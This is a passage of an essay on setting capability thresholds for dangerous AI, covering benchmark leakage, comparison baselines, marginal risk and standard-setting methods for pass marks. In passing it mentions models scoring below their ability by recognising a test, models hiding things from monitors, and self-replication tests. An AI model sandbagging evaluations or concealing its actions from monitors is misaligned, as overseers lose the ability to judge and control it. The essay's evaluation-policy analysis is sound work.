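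They sensibly set the cutoff for l_z from the results of 171 ordinary models. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* explains, l_z does not follow the standard normal distribution when ability is estimated, so a cutoff from a textbook table would give the wrong rate of false alarms.

### Which way the error runs

Leaked items raise scores, so a developer who takes the scores at face value will add safeguards too early. This is safer than adding them too late, and a low score is still evidence of low capability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports that the model solved 25% of the 40 public Cybench challenges within ten attempts, while three comparable models solved between 17.5% and 27.5%. If some of those solutions came from memory, the models were less capable than their scores suggest.

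Leaked items do damage when a model scores high, because they give the developer a reason to discount the score. Suppose a model scores 62 out of 100 on the virology test and answers every leaked item correctly. If 5 items leaked, it solved 57 of the other 95, or 60%, which still reaches the pass mark. If 30 leaked, it solved 32 of the other 70, or 46%, which does not. The decision about safeguards then depends on the developer's guess about how many items leaked, which outsiders cannot check without the training data. A developer who wants to discount a high score should have to show how far it drops on new items, and treat the threshold as reached until then.

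Xiao and Cheng found that switching from the original to the reworded questions left the ranking of 47 public models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997. That is reassuring for developers who only want to know which model is best. But whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its score, and a leak that raises every model's score equally can push them all over the threshold without changing their order.

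The more dangerous error comes from removing hazardous texts from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that might help with weapons. They took their list of suspicious terms from documents that the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, had collected to make models forget such material. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP-Bio than an unfiltered one, with no visible loss of general ability, but they could still use the missing knowledge when given it, for instance through a search tool.

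Filtering training data is a reasonable safeguard, and it does make models less knowledgeable. But it may lower a model's score on a test taken without documents or search by more than it reduces the help the model could give someone who has the right papers. WMDP-Bio's questions are deliberately harmless stand-ins, so results on them do not measure how large that difference would be for a real weapon. A model may also score below its ability for other reasons, such as recognising that it is being tested.

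An evaluator has to give the model the literature while keeping the answers from it. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of material. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for cyber tests, in which models can install software and visit approved websites but not browse freely. Full internet access may be the most realistic condition for some tasks, so any restriction could make a model look less capable than it would be when used by an attacker.

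### Secrecy and scrutiny

Keeping the items private is the obvious defence, especially since a leak is permanent. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its test set private, publishes the models' scores, and releases only a few sample questions that are not in the test. Secrecy matters even more for tests about weapons, because the questions and answers may themselves be hazardous. Anthropic concluded in an early post, *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, that building biology tests from expert knowledge requires trusted partners and strong information security.

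Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a private test. SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, publishes the logs of models on its leaderboard. After users discovered that models could read future fixes in a project's version history, other people went back through the logs to see how much this had affected the results. With a private test, only the people who hold it can check the logs this way or find wrong answer keys. If the holder is also the model's developer, the public has to trust the company's account of the score and of any leak it blames for the score.

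CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of the test and holding back the rest. If even that is too risky, evaluators can publish how they configured the test and how they checked for cheating. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, mixes public tasks with private ones. If the two parts are equally difficult, a mixed test also lets evaluators check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public part.

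When an outside evaluator tests a model over the internet, private test items pass through the developer's servers, so the evaluator needs an assurance that the developer will not keep them for training. A developer could also raise the score on a private test without seeing its items, by training the model on enough exercises of the same kind.

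## Fixed standards and comparison groups

Suppose a model scores 55 out of 100 on a virology test that is far from saturated and has no leaked items. The developer still has to compare that score with something to learn whether the model is dangerous. The developer could use a description of what a person would need to know to make a weapon, or the scores of other test takers, such as virologists or last year's model. Virologists and models change over time, so a threshold based on their scores can move without anyone rewriting it.

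### Two ways to interpret a score

The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew this distinction in 1963. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares a test taker with a described body of knowledge or skill, and a norm-referenced one compares them with other test takers. In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the educational testing specialist James Popham traces the idea to the Second World War, when Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. The military had a limited number of places to fill, so it mostly needed to know how each trainee ranked against earlier ones.

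In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through a subject in small steps and must get each step right before moving on. Its designers kept revising their materials until nearly every student learned nearly everything. Scores bunched near the maximum, so ranking the students became pointless. Glaser proposed measuring how much of the subject each student had mastered instead. This partly solves the problem of saturation, because a perfect score on a representative test is good evidence of mastery even if everyone else has one too.

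Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from 250 difficult words. A pupil who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list. The same score could put the pupil at the 98th percentile in one comparison group and the 30th in another. Kaufman and Licthenbeger, in *Meaning by Norm?*, use the example of a girl called Emma, who is at the 86th percentile for both intelligence and shoe size. Her percentile shows that her feet are larger than most in her comparison group, but not what size shoe she needs.

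Strictly speaking, "criterion-referenced" describes how a score is interpreted, and the same test can support both criterion-referenced and norm-referenced interpretations. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the virology test VCT can be reported as 48.3% of questions correct or as more than twice the expert average.

*A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm referencing*, a paper on British exams, describes a stricter form of criterion-referencing in which a student must reach a set level in every part of the subject to get a certain grade. This rule suits thresholds for weapons capabilities fairly well, because making a weapon takes a series of steps. A model that gives excellent help with four steps and none with the fifth may have a high average score and still leave a novice stuck.

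The description must also be specific enough to test. Popham complains about a reading standard so broad that teachers could not tell what it was meant to measure. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for known weapons has a similar problem.

Most AI thresholds combine a fixed standard with a comparison to a group of people. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed standard for harm, since the weapons must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. It defines the required ability by comparison with people. A well-resourced team must be able to do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. To apply this threshold, an evaluator has to know how good those specialists are and what the team could have done without the model.

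### What happened to IQ scores

Intelligence tests are the best-documented case of a fixed cutoff on a scale that depends on a comparison group. Publishers give a new test to a representative sample and set the scale so that the sample's average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About 2.3% of the sample scores below 70, which is two standard deviations below the average. Replacing an old sample with a new one is called renorming.

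In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' performance on IQ tests had been improving by about 3 points a decade. At that rate, today's average is 106 on norms that are 20 years old. A score of 70 is then 36 points, or 2.4 standard deviations, below the average, and about 0.8% of people score lower. If a school district with 100,000 typical children switched from the old norms to new ones, the number scoring below 70 would rise from about 800 to about 2,300, even though the children were the same.

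Renorming an IQ test can affect who is diagnosed with intellectual disability, because schools and doctors have long used a score of about 70 as one criterion, along with difficulties in everyday life. In a 2003 study of American pupils by Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci, those with scores in the borderline or mildly disabled range lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them on a renormed test. They were also more likely to receive a diagnosis than similar pupils retested on the old one.

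In some American criminal cases, a few IQ points can decide whether the state may execute someone. The Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) but left the definition to the states, and several used an IQ cutoff of 70. A defendant who scored 74 on norms 20 years out of date would score about 68 on current ones. In 2005 a federal appeals court told a lower court to consider this kind of adjustment (*Walker v. True*), while Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to make one (*Bowling v. Commonwealth*). In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled that states cannot treat 70 as a rigid cutoff and ignore the test's margin of error. The ruling concerned random error in a score, not outdated norms.

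There is a decent argument for comparing people with their contemporaries when diagnosing a disability, because how well someone copes depends partly on what others expect, and expectations change. The argument is much weaker for comparing AI models with their rivals when assessing the risk of biological weapons, since a pathogen doesn't become less deadly when other models get better at virology.

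Renorming a test against a stronger comparison group lowers scores. On an IQ test, this brings more people under the cutoff for a diagnosis. AI safeguards apply to models that score above a threshold, so the same change exempts more models from them.

### Recentring the SAT

The SAT, an American college admissions test, shows how a comparison group can become a fixed standard. Its scale assigned 500 to the average score of about 10,000 students who took the test in 1941. The testing organisation then linked later versions to that scale, so that 500 continued to stand for the same performance as the students changed. Angoff (1974), in *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT*, discussed why a measure such as the inch or the SAT scale has to be stable.

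By the early 1990s the average SAT verbal score had dropped to about 424, partly because a much broader group of students was taking the test. In 1995 the College Board reset the scale so that students who finished school in 1990 would average about 500. An old verbal score of 420 became 500. A college that kept its cutoff at 500 would have started admitting students who used to fall 80 points short. The College Board published conversion tables so that colleges could update their cutoffs.

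Moving the average back to the middle of the scale also lowered the test's ceiling. Every verbal score from 730 to 800 on the old scale became 800, so colleges could no longer tell those students apart by their verbal scores.

### Human experts

AI developers like to compare models with human experts because "better than a virologist" is easy to understand. But the result depends on which experts they choose. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the test makers' own experts scored about 81%. People with PhDs whom OpenAI later recruited averaged about 70% on the same questions. The gap is partly because the test makers had picked mainly questions that their experts had answered correctly. A model that scored 75% would be above one group of experts and below the other.

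Pay and working conditions also affect how well a comparison group scores. Suppose a developer gives the hypothetical virology test to general microbiologists, pays them a flat fee, and allows five minutes per question. They have little reason to double-check their answers, and they average 45. A second group of specialists answer only questions in their own field, have an hour for each, and earn a bonus for every correct answer. They average 70. The model that scored 55 is above "expert level" if the first group sets the standard and well below it if the second does.

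A developer will prefer the comparison with 45 if it wants to advertise the model, and with 70 if it wants to avoid the cost of safeguards. The developer should recruit the experts before seeing the model's score, and publish their fields, pay, time limits and tools, to prevent it from choosing the comparison afterward. The right group depends on the threat. CB-2 concerns a substitute for a scarce specialist, so it makes sense to use highly motivated specialists working in their own field.

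Small panels add random error. If ten experts average 60 and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts runs from about 53 to 67. A model that scores 55 could then be above or below that average, even if the experts were the right people and tried hard.

For CB-1, an expert baseline can be too high no matter how well the developer measures it. Someone with basic training might score 10 on the virology test. A model that scores 35 could help that person considerably, even if a virologist scores 60. So a developer can't show that a model is useless to novices just by showing that it scores below experts.

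### Novices using existing tools

A more relevant comparison for CB-1 is between what novices can do with the model and what they can do with the tools they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with a ladder. Someone who wants to cause harm starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training, materials or equipment. An AI model may add more, and the danger depends partly on how many are still missing. The same model could therefore be of little use to a novice with no laboratory but very useful to a well-equipped team.

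The tools people already have keep improving. Suppose 10% of novices could write a workable laboratory protocol with the tools of 2021, 30% can do it with the tools of 2026, and 35% can do it with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with 2021 but only five compared with 2026. If the developer has promised safeguards for a gain of 20 points, whether it has to provide them depends on which year is used for comparison.

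A baseline can change even when its description stays the same. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using the internet alone. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so a group with "the internet alone" may get help from a language model. If researchers repeated the study and found a smaller ratio, they would have to check whether the model had become less helpful or the comparison group had received more help.

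### The current frontier

Comparing a new model with the best existing ones is cheap, since developers are already testing those models. It is also the easiest comparison to get wrong. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards whenever a model gains at least 10 points over its predecessor, and each generation gains 5:

| Generation | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over the original model |
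|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | | |
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 20 |

The developer never has to add safeguards, although its models have gained 20 points over four generations. If it had compared every model with the original, it would have had to add them at generation 2.

Comparing each model with its predecessor also makes the outcome depend on the release schedule. A developer that skipped generations 1 and 3 would see gains of 10 points and have to act, but it could reach any score without having to act if it released small updates every month instead.

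This could easily happen with real scores, such as those on Anthropic's creative biology questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 gained another 7.9. Neither step would have met a 10-point trigger, but together they total 11.5 points in a little over four months.

One of Anthropic's rules avoids most of this problem. The company must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model for which it has already published one. A model without a published analysis does not join the comparison group. With steps of 5 points and a limit of 10, the developer could therefore skip the analysis for generation 1 but not for generation 2. If it did publish one for generation 1, the baseline would move up, but at least the public would have the analysis. This approach works less well for safeguards, because analysing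 a model does not make its successor safer.

A standard based on comparison with the whole industry also moves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It recommends a basic level of outside auditing for all of them and a higher level for the companies closest to the state of the art. The definition is a reasonable way to direct a small number of auditors to the newest systems, but it would make a poor danger threshold, because a model that can help someone make a weapon would no longer be covered once it was more than a year behind.

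### Models of a fixed date

Anthropic addresses this drift in a footnote to CB-2. When it considers what a team could "otherwise" do without a specialist, it assumes that the best AI models available are those of 2023. Improvements since then count towards the threshold, however gradual they were and whichever company made them. OpenAI's 2021 baseline serves the same purpose, as does Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI.

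The choice of date still matters because a model about as good as the best models of 2023 adds nothing by Anthropic's standard but might add a lot by OpenAI's. Anthropic also gives no date for CB-1, so "significantly help" could mean more help than people get from the models of 2023 or more than they get today. Adding the footnote to CB-1 would be a simple improvement.

Keeping a comparison group fixed at a past date is easier with models than with people. A developer can store an old model and give it next year's test, whereas nobody can give a modern SAT to the students of 1941. The developer would also have to store the old tools, because an old model may do much better with new software around it. People cannot forget what they have learned from newer models, so the developer would have to estimate what today's novices would have managed in 2023, and that estimate will become less reliable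 every year.

A fixed baseline is also a worse fit for cyberattacks, because their success depends on current defences. A model that could have defeated a typical bank's defences in 2023 may fail against the same bank now, since defenders can use AI too. CSIS reports that systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

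A developer has good reason to measure attack skills against current defenders, provided it chooses defenders who are likely to be attacked. A small hospital, for example, may still have the defences of 2023. The developer should also keep the fixed comparison, which would show whether attackers were getting stronger even while the best defenders kept up.

### Marginal risk

The choice of baseline affects how a developer responds to a dangerous model as well as how it measures the danger. A developer may accept that its model is dangerous but argue that it adds little to the danger from existing models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

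The argument is strongest when a comparable model is free to download. Attackers can copy that model, remove its safeguards and keep it forever, so withholding another one would prevent little harm, and it would deprive doctors and scientists of a useful tool. CSIS likewise wants evaluators to measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, because impressive results may involve abilities that were never what held the actor back. Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers will set the pace is another reason to consider what rivals are doing.

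The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. In the made-up case from earlier, the expected number of successful biological attacks was 0.01 a year without AI and 0.1 with a capable model freely available. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models without safeguards. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers use the other four, and the expected number stays at 0.1. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, but together the five have raised the expected number tenfold. Only a rule that applies to all five would bring it back down.

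Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. The first of the five developers to release such a model adds 0.09 expected successes a year and the other four add none, although all five models are the same. A developer that expects to argue that its model adds no marginal risk therefore has an incentive to wait until another developer has released one.

Whether a rival's model "unavoidably" adds risk depends on how the model is released. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But a rival that offers its model only through its own servers can still add safeguards or switch the model off, so the risk from that model is avoidable. Treating that risk as a permanent part of the background gives the least careful company too much influence over what other companies may do.

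In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk during planning, compares the risk with those criteria, and reduces it until it is acceptable. A marginal argument instead allows a developer to proceed with a risk that fails those criteria, on the grounds that others have already imposed a similar one.

Anthropic allows the marginal-risk argument on certain conditions. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. If Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how that comparison affected its judgment. It must describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage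 regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the Risk Report only with explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These conditions make the reasoning easier to check, but Anthropic sets no limit on the absolute risk it could accept this way.

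Comparison with rivals can also make a developer more careful. Anthropic makes two promises, which apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed its competitors' overall safety, delaying its own models if necessary. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make such a case itself or loses its lead. Anthropic admits it will often lack the evidence about rivals that both promises require.

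Marginal risk belongs in the decision about what to do, after the developer has judged the model's capability against a fixed baseline. If the threshold compares the model with its rivals, the model counts as less dangerous when rivals have similar capabilities, and outsiders may never learn that the developer relied on that comparison.

### Limits relative to people

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using people in general as a comparison group. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is a version of the if-then promise and requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each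 capability threshold.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Downes, who writes about learning technology, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether he is right depends partly on whether human ability includes what people can do with AI.

Suppose an unaided person scores 100 on some scale of ability, and the rule allows AI to be 50 points ahead of people. If only unaided ability counts, the limit is 150. Now suppose that a person working with AI gains 60% of the AI's advantage. With an AI at 150, that person scores 130, so the limit rises to 180. With an AI at 180, the person scores 148, and the limit rises to 198. If g is the allowed lead and s is the share of the AI's advantage that a person gains by using it, the limit eventually settles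 at

100 + g / (1 − s)

With g = 50, the limit is 225 when s = 0.6 and 600 when s = 0.9, and it grows without bound as s approaches 1. Downes's criticism is therefore correct if people gain nearly all of the AI's advantage and the rule counts it as their own. A limit based on unaided ability would be much firmer because unaided ability changes slowly.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This gives no obvious measure of a model's lead over people, so OpenAI would need some other way to place people on the scale. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things.

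Constantin notes that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A comparison with people works well here because monitoring fails when a model can hide things its monitors cannot find. Evaluators could test this by planting known misconduct in a model's records and measuring how much the reviewers catch. They would have to report results with and without AI help separately, since the help is only as trustworthy as the AI providing it.

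## How the pass mark is set

A developer that has described the danger and chosen a comparison group still needs to set a pass mark. In the hypothetical virology test, the advisers simply estimated that it should be 60 out of 100. Exam boards need a pass mark for every school exam and medical licensing exam, and they call the procedures for choosing it standard setting.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) uses measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the lowest level of ability that is good enough for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the point on a test's scale that represents that level. A capability threshold is a kind of performance standard, and its pass mark is the passing score. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*,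 warn that even perfect judges with a perfect method would not find a "true" passing score, because there isn't one. Standard setting makes people explain their judgments in enough detail for others to check them.

### Angoff: estimating item by item

William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. The judges first agree on what a borderline test taker, someone just skilled enough to pass, can do. Each judge then estimates the probability that this person would answer each item correctly. Judges who find that hard can imagine 100 borderline test takers and estimate how many would get the item right. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score they expect from a borderline test taker, and the pass mark is the average of these scores across judges.

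Suppose a test has four items, and the judges' average estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The pass mark is

0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.4 out of 4

Scores are whole numbers, so a test taker needs 3 to reach the pass mark of 2.4. If the virology test had 25 items of each of these four kinds, its pass mark would be 25 × 2.4 = 60.

Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges. When estimates for an item differ by more than about 10 percentage points, a judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and all the judges may then revise their estimates. Judges who know the right answers may think the items are easier than they are, which raises the pass mark and clears models that the developer should have caught. To counter this, the judges take the test themselves before seeing the answers.

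An Angoff pass mark is also too high for this purpose even if every estimate is right. It equals the expected score of a borderline test taker, so a model exactly at the threshold would score below it about half the time. On the 100-item test, that model's score would vary around 60 with a standard deviation of about 4.4 if its successes on different items were independent. To detect the model 95% of the time, the developer would have to lower the pass mark to 53.

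Some specialists doubt that anyone can make these estimates. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to judge how likely a minimally acceptable person is to answer each item correctly. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, also about medical exams, warns that judges may have very different borderline candidates in mind.

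The pass mark also depends on the method used to set it. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had the same six professors set a pass mark for the same 250 items in four ways. Angoff's method gave 71.3 out of 100, the bookmark method 64.5, and the other two about 62. If all the items counted equally, the highest and lowest marks were about 23 questions apart. The Angoff result was also above 70, the highest pass mark the professors had said they would accept when using one of the other methods.

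### Bookmark: finding a place in the order

The bookmark method requires less of the judges. The organisers arrange the items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, using difficulties that an IRT model has estimated from real test takers' answers. Each judge works through the booklet and places a bookmark at the first item they think a borderline test taker would not be likely to get right. "Likely" usually means a probability of at least 67%.

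The pass mark is not the number of items before the bookmark, since a borderline test taker will miss some of those and solve some of the later ones. The organisers first work out the ability that gives a 67% chance on the last item before the bookmark. In the simplest IRT model, where every item has a discrimination of 1, that ability is

θ = b + ln(0.67 / 0.33) = b + 0.708

where b is the item's difficulty. They then add up the chances that someone of this ability has on all the items. Take a test of five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the judges put the bookmark after the third. The borderline ability is 0.708, and the chances are 94%, 85%, 67%, 43% and 22%, so the pass mark is 3.1 out of 5.

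If "likely" meant 50% and the bookmark stayed in the same place, the pass mark would be 2.5. Judges ought to move the bookmark when the definition changes, but Cizek and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how consistently people can apply any such probability. A developer that uses this method should therefore publish the probability along with the pass mark.

For AI, the method needs models that fail some of the items, because an item that every model solves has no usable difficulty estimate. It also assumes that items rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for all test takers. A ranking based on virologists' answers may not hold for a model trained on the published research that cannot interpret a photograph of a cell culture.

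### Contrasting groups: judging real cases

The contrasting-groups method uses real test takers instead of an imaginary one. Judges who know the test takers' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified groups. The organisers then calculate what share of the people at each score are qualified. They smooth out random variation, for instance by averaging each score's share with those of neighbouring scores, and put the pass mark where the share reaches 50%. In a variant from a clinical skills assessment, *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* plots the distribution of each group's scores and sets the mark where the curves cross.

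Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis and is the only one that lets the organisers estimate how often each kind of error will occur. They suggest at least 100 people in each group.

Imagine that experts could do this for hundreds of AI models, judging which ones could coach a novice through making a weapon:

| Score on the virology test | Share of models judged able to coach a novice |
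|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1% |
| 30–39 | 4% |
| 40–49 | 15% |
| 50–59 | 35% |
| 60–69 | 60% |
| 70–79 | 85% |

The 50% point is at about 60, so these invented figures would support the advisers' pass mark if both kinds of error were equally bad.

### A borderline dangerous model

All three methods rely on experience that nobody has with AI and biological weapons. A teacher who has taught hundreds of pupils can picture a borderline one. A borderline model for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold would only just "significantly help" someone with basic training to make and use a weapon. No expert has watched a novice do this with a model's help, let alone compared models that barely met the threshold with ones that fell slightly short.

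Experts could get some relevant experience from safe substitutes. They could watch novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with help from models of different strengths, and note which kinds of help get people past the points where they usually fail. Virologists who train students already know a lot about this. The experts could also apply the contrasting-groups method to human tutors, giving the test both to people who have coached beginners through difficult laboratory work and to people who have tried and failed. But a model with the same score as a good human tutor may be a worse tutor, because it can't see the novice's hands, or a better one, because it is available at any hour and covers more subjects.

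Cyber experts are better placed because they can study real intrusions by AI models, such as the one at Hugging Face, and compare them with failed attempts. A pass mark for hacking could therefore be based partly on actual cases, whereas one for biological weapons will depend on analogies. Zieky and Perie require judges to understand both what the test takers can do and what level is needed for the test's purpose. A panel for biological weapons would need people who know how models behave and people who know how weapons programmes fail, and few people know both.

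### What each kind of mistake costs

Putting the pass mark at the 50% point makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has crossed the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards to a model that has not crossed it, the mistake costs C_false. If it leaves them off a model that has, the mistake costs C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

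p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 50%. If a miss is twice as bad, it should act above 33%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it should act above 1/51, or about 2%. In the invented table, that moves the pass mark from about 60 to just under 30.

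A ratio of 50 is not extreme. In the made-up case of 100 would-be attackers, safeguards reduced the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.019 a year. If each attack did $200 billion of damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the safeguards would prevent about $16 billion of expected damage a year. If needless safeguards cost $300 million a year in lost business and blocked research, a miss would be 54 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thought attackers were ten times rarer would get a ratio of about 5 and act at a probability of 16%.

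Zieky and Perie consider the choice between the two errors a matter of values that data cannot settle. In education, a panel of judges usually only recommends a pass mark, and a public body such as a state board decides. An AI developer usually does both. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, while a miss mostly harms the public, so a developer that considered only its own interests would set the mark too high. Under the professional standards that Cizek and colleagues quote, a licensing exam's pass mark should depend on what the job requires and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass. The corresponding rule for AI would be never to raise a pass mark to allow a launch.

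Under this rule, a pass mark can also go out of date even if the test hasn't changed. Suppose models past the threshold score below 60 only 5% of the time, while models short of it do so 90% of the time. If a model had a 10% chance of being past the threshold before the test, a score below 60 reduces that chance to 0.6%, and the developer need not act. If a stronger model had a 50% chance beforehand, the same score reduces it only to 5.3%, which is still above 2%. As models improve in general, a developer needs a lower score to be equally sure that the next one is safe.

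Another approach is to state the tolerable risk directly. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests defining thresholds as yearly risks before safeguards. If a developer chose 1 in 10,000 for the level Anthropic calls ASL-4, the lower ASL-3 level would start at 1 in a million. This would show the public how much risk the developer accepts, but someone would still have to translate that risk into test scores.

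### What a few failures can rule out

Suppose a model tries a task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, assuming the attempts are independent. The highest success rate that 95% confidence still allows is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

A model that has failed all 20 of its test attempts could still have a success rate of about one in seven. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

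| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic limits the contrasting-groups method. To show that fewer than 2% of the models at some score are dangerous, experts would have to examine 149 models with about that score and find none dangerous. There are far too few distinct frontier models for this, and models from the same developer are too similar to count as independent cases.

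Attempts by one model may not be independent either, because a fault in its tools can make all of them fail. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes cyber tests on which Meta reported weak results. When other researchers repeated one set of these tests with a better setup, the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. More attempts with the original setup would have made the low rate look more certain without correcting it.

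Combining tests can raise the chance of missing a dangerous model. If making a weapon requires five skills, a developer can argue that a model that fails the test for any one of them is below the threshold. But suppose a model at the threshold has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck. If these chances are independent, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 5%, the developer would have to set the pass mark for each test low enough that such a model fails it only about 1% of the time.

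### Safety buffers and early warnings

A model can also become more dangerous after the test, through further training or because users find better ways to work with it. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the pass mark below the level the developer fears. For the virology test, the developer might start from 53, the mark that allows for chance. If it expected training before the next test to add 5 points and better tools to add 4, it would lower the mark to 44.

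In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic set its buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvements in technique. The company planned tests that would trigger when a model was still that far below the danger level, and promised to run them each time effective compute grew fourfold, as well as every three months. A model that just escaped the trigger at one test would have grown at most fourfold by the next, so it would still be below the danger level by a factor of at least 1.5. If the tests triggered and the necessary security was not ready, the company would pause training.

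The policy also set a numerical pass mark for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The model had to pass at least half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours each. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one. But a model with a true success rate of 10% on each task would pass a given task only 65% of the time. On the five placeholder tasks in the policy, it would have fallen short of the pass mark about 23% of the time.

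Nobody had shown that a model passing half of these tasks was a factor of six short of danger. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about its exact size. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, and informal forecasts of how much the model's scores would rise before the next full assessment. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

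Anthropic was right that the number six had little justification. But not knowing how large a buffer should be is a reason to make it large, or to set a provisional one with a review date. The new wording still required some buffer, but outsiders could no longer check how large it was. Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six months, because frequent testing had crowded out better testing. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, a commentary on the change, accepts six months for now but argues that it will be too long once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster.

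Some developers set an early-warning mark below the main threshold to prompt preparation or closer testing. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research, and aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached it. According to a November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for the company's first level of cyber uplift without reaching the level itself. An early warning gives a developer time to prepare, provided it is far enough below the main threshold that a model does not cross both in one generation.

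### What developers publish

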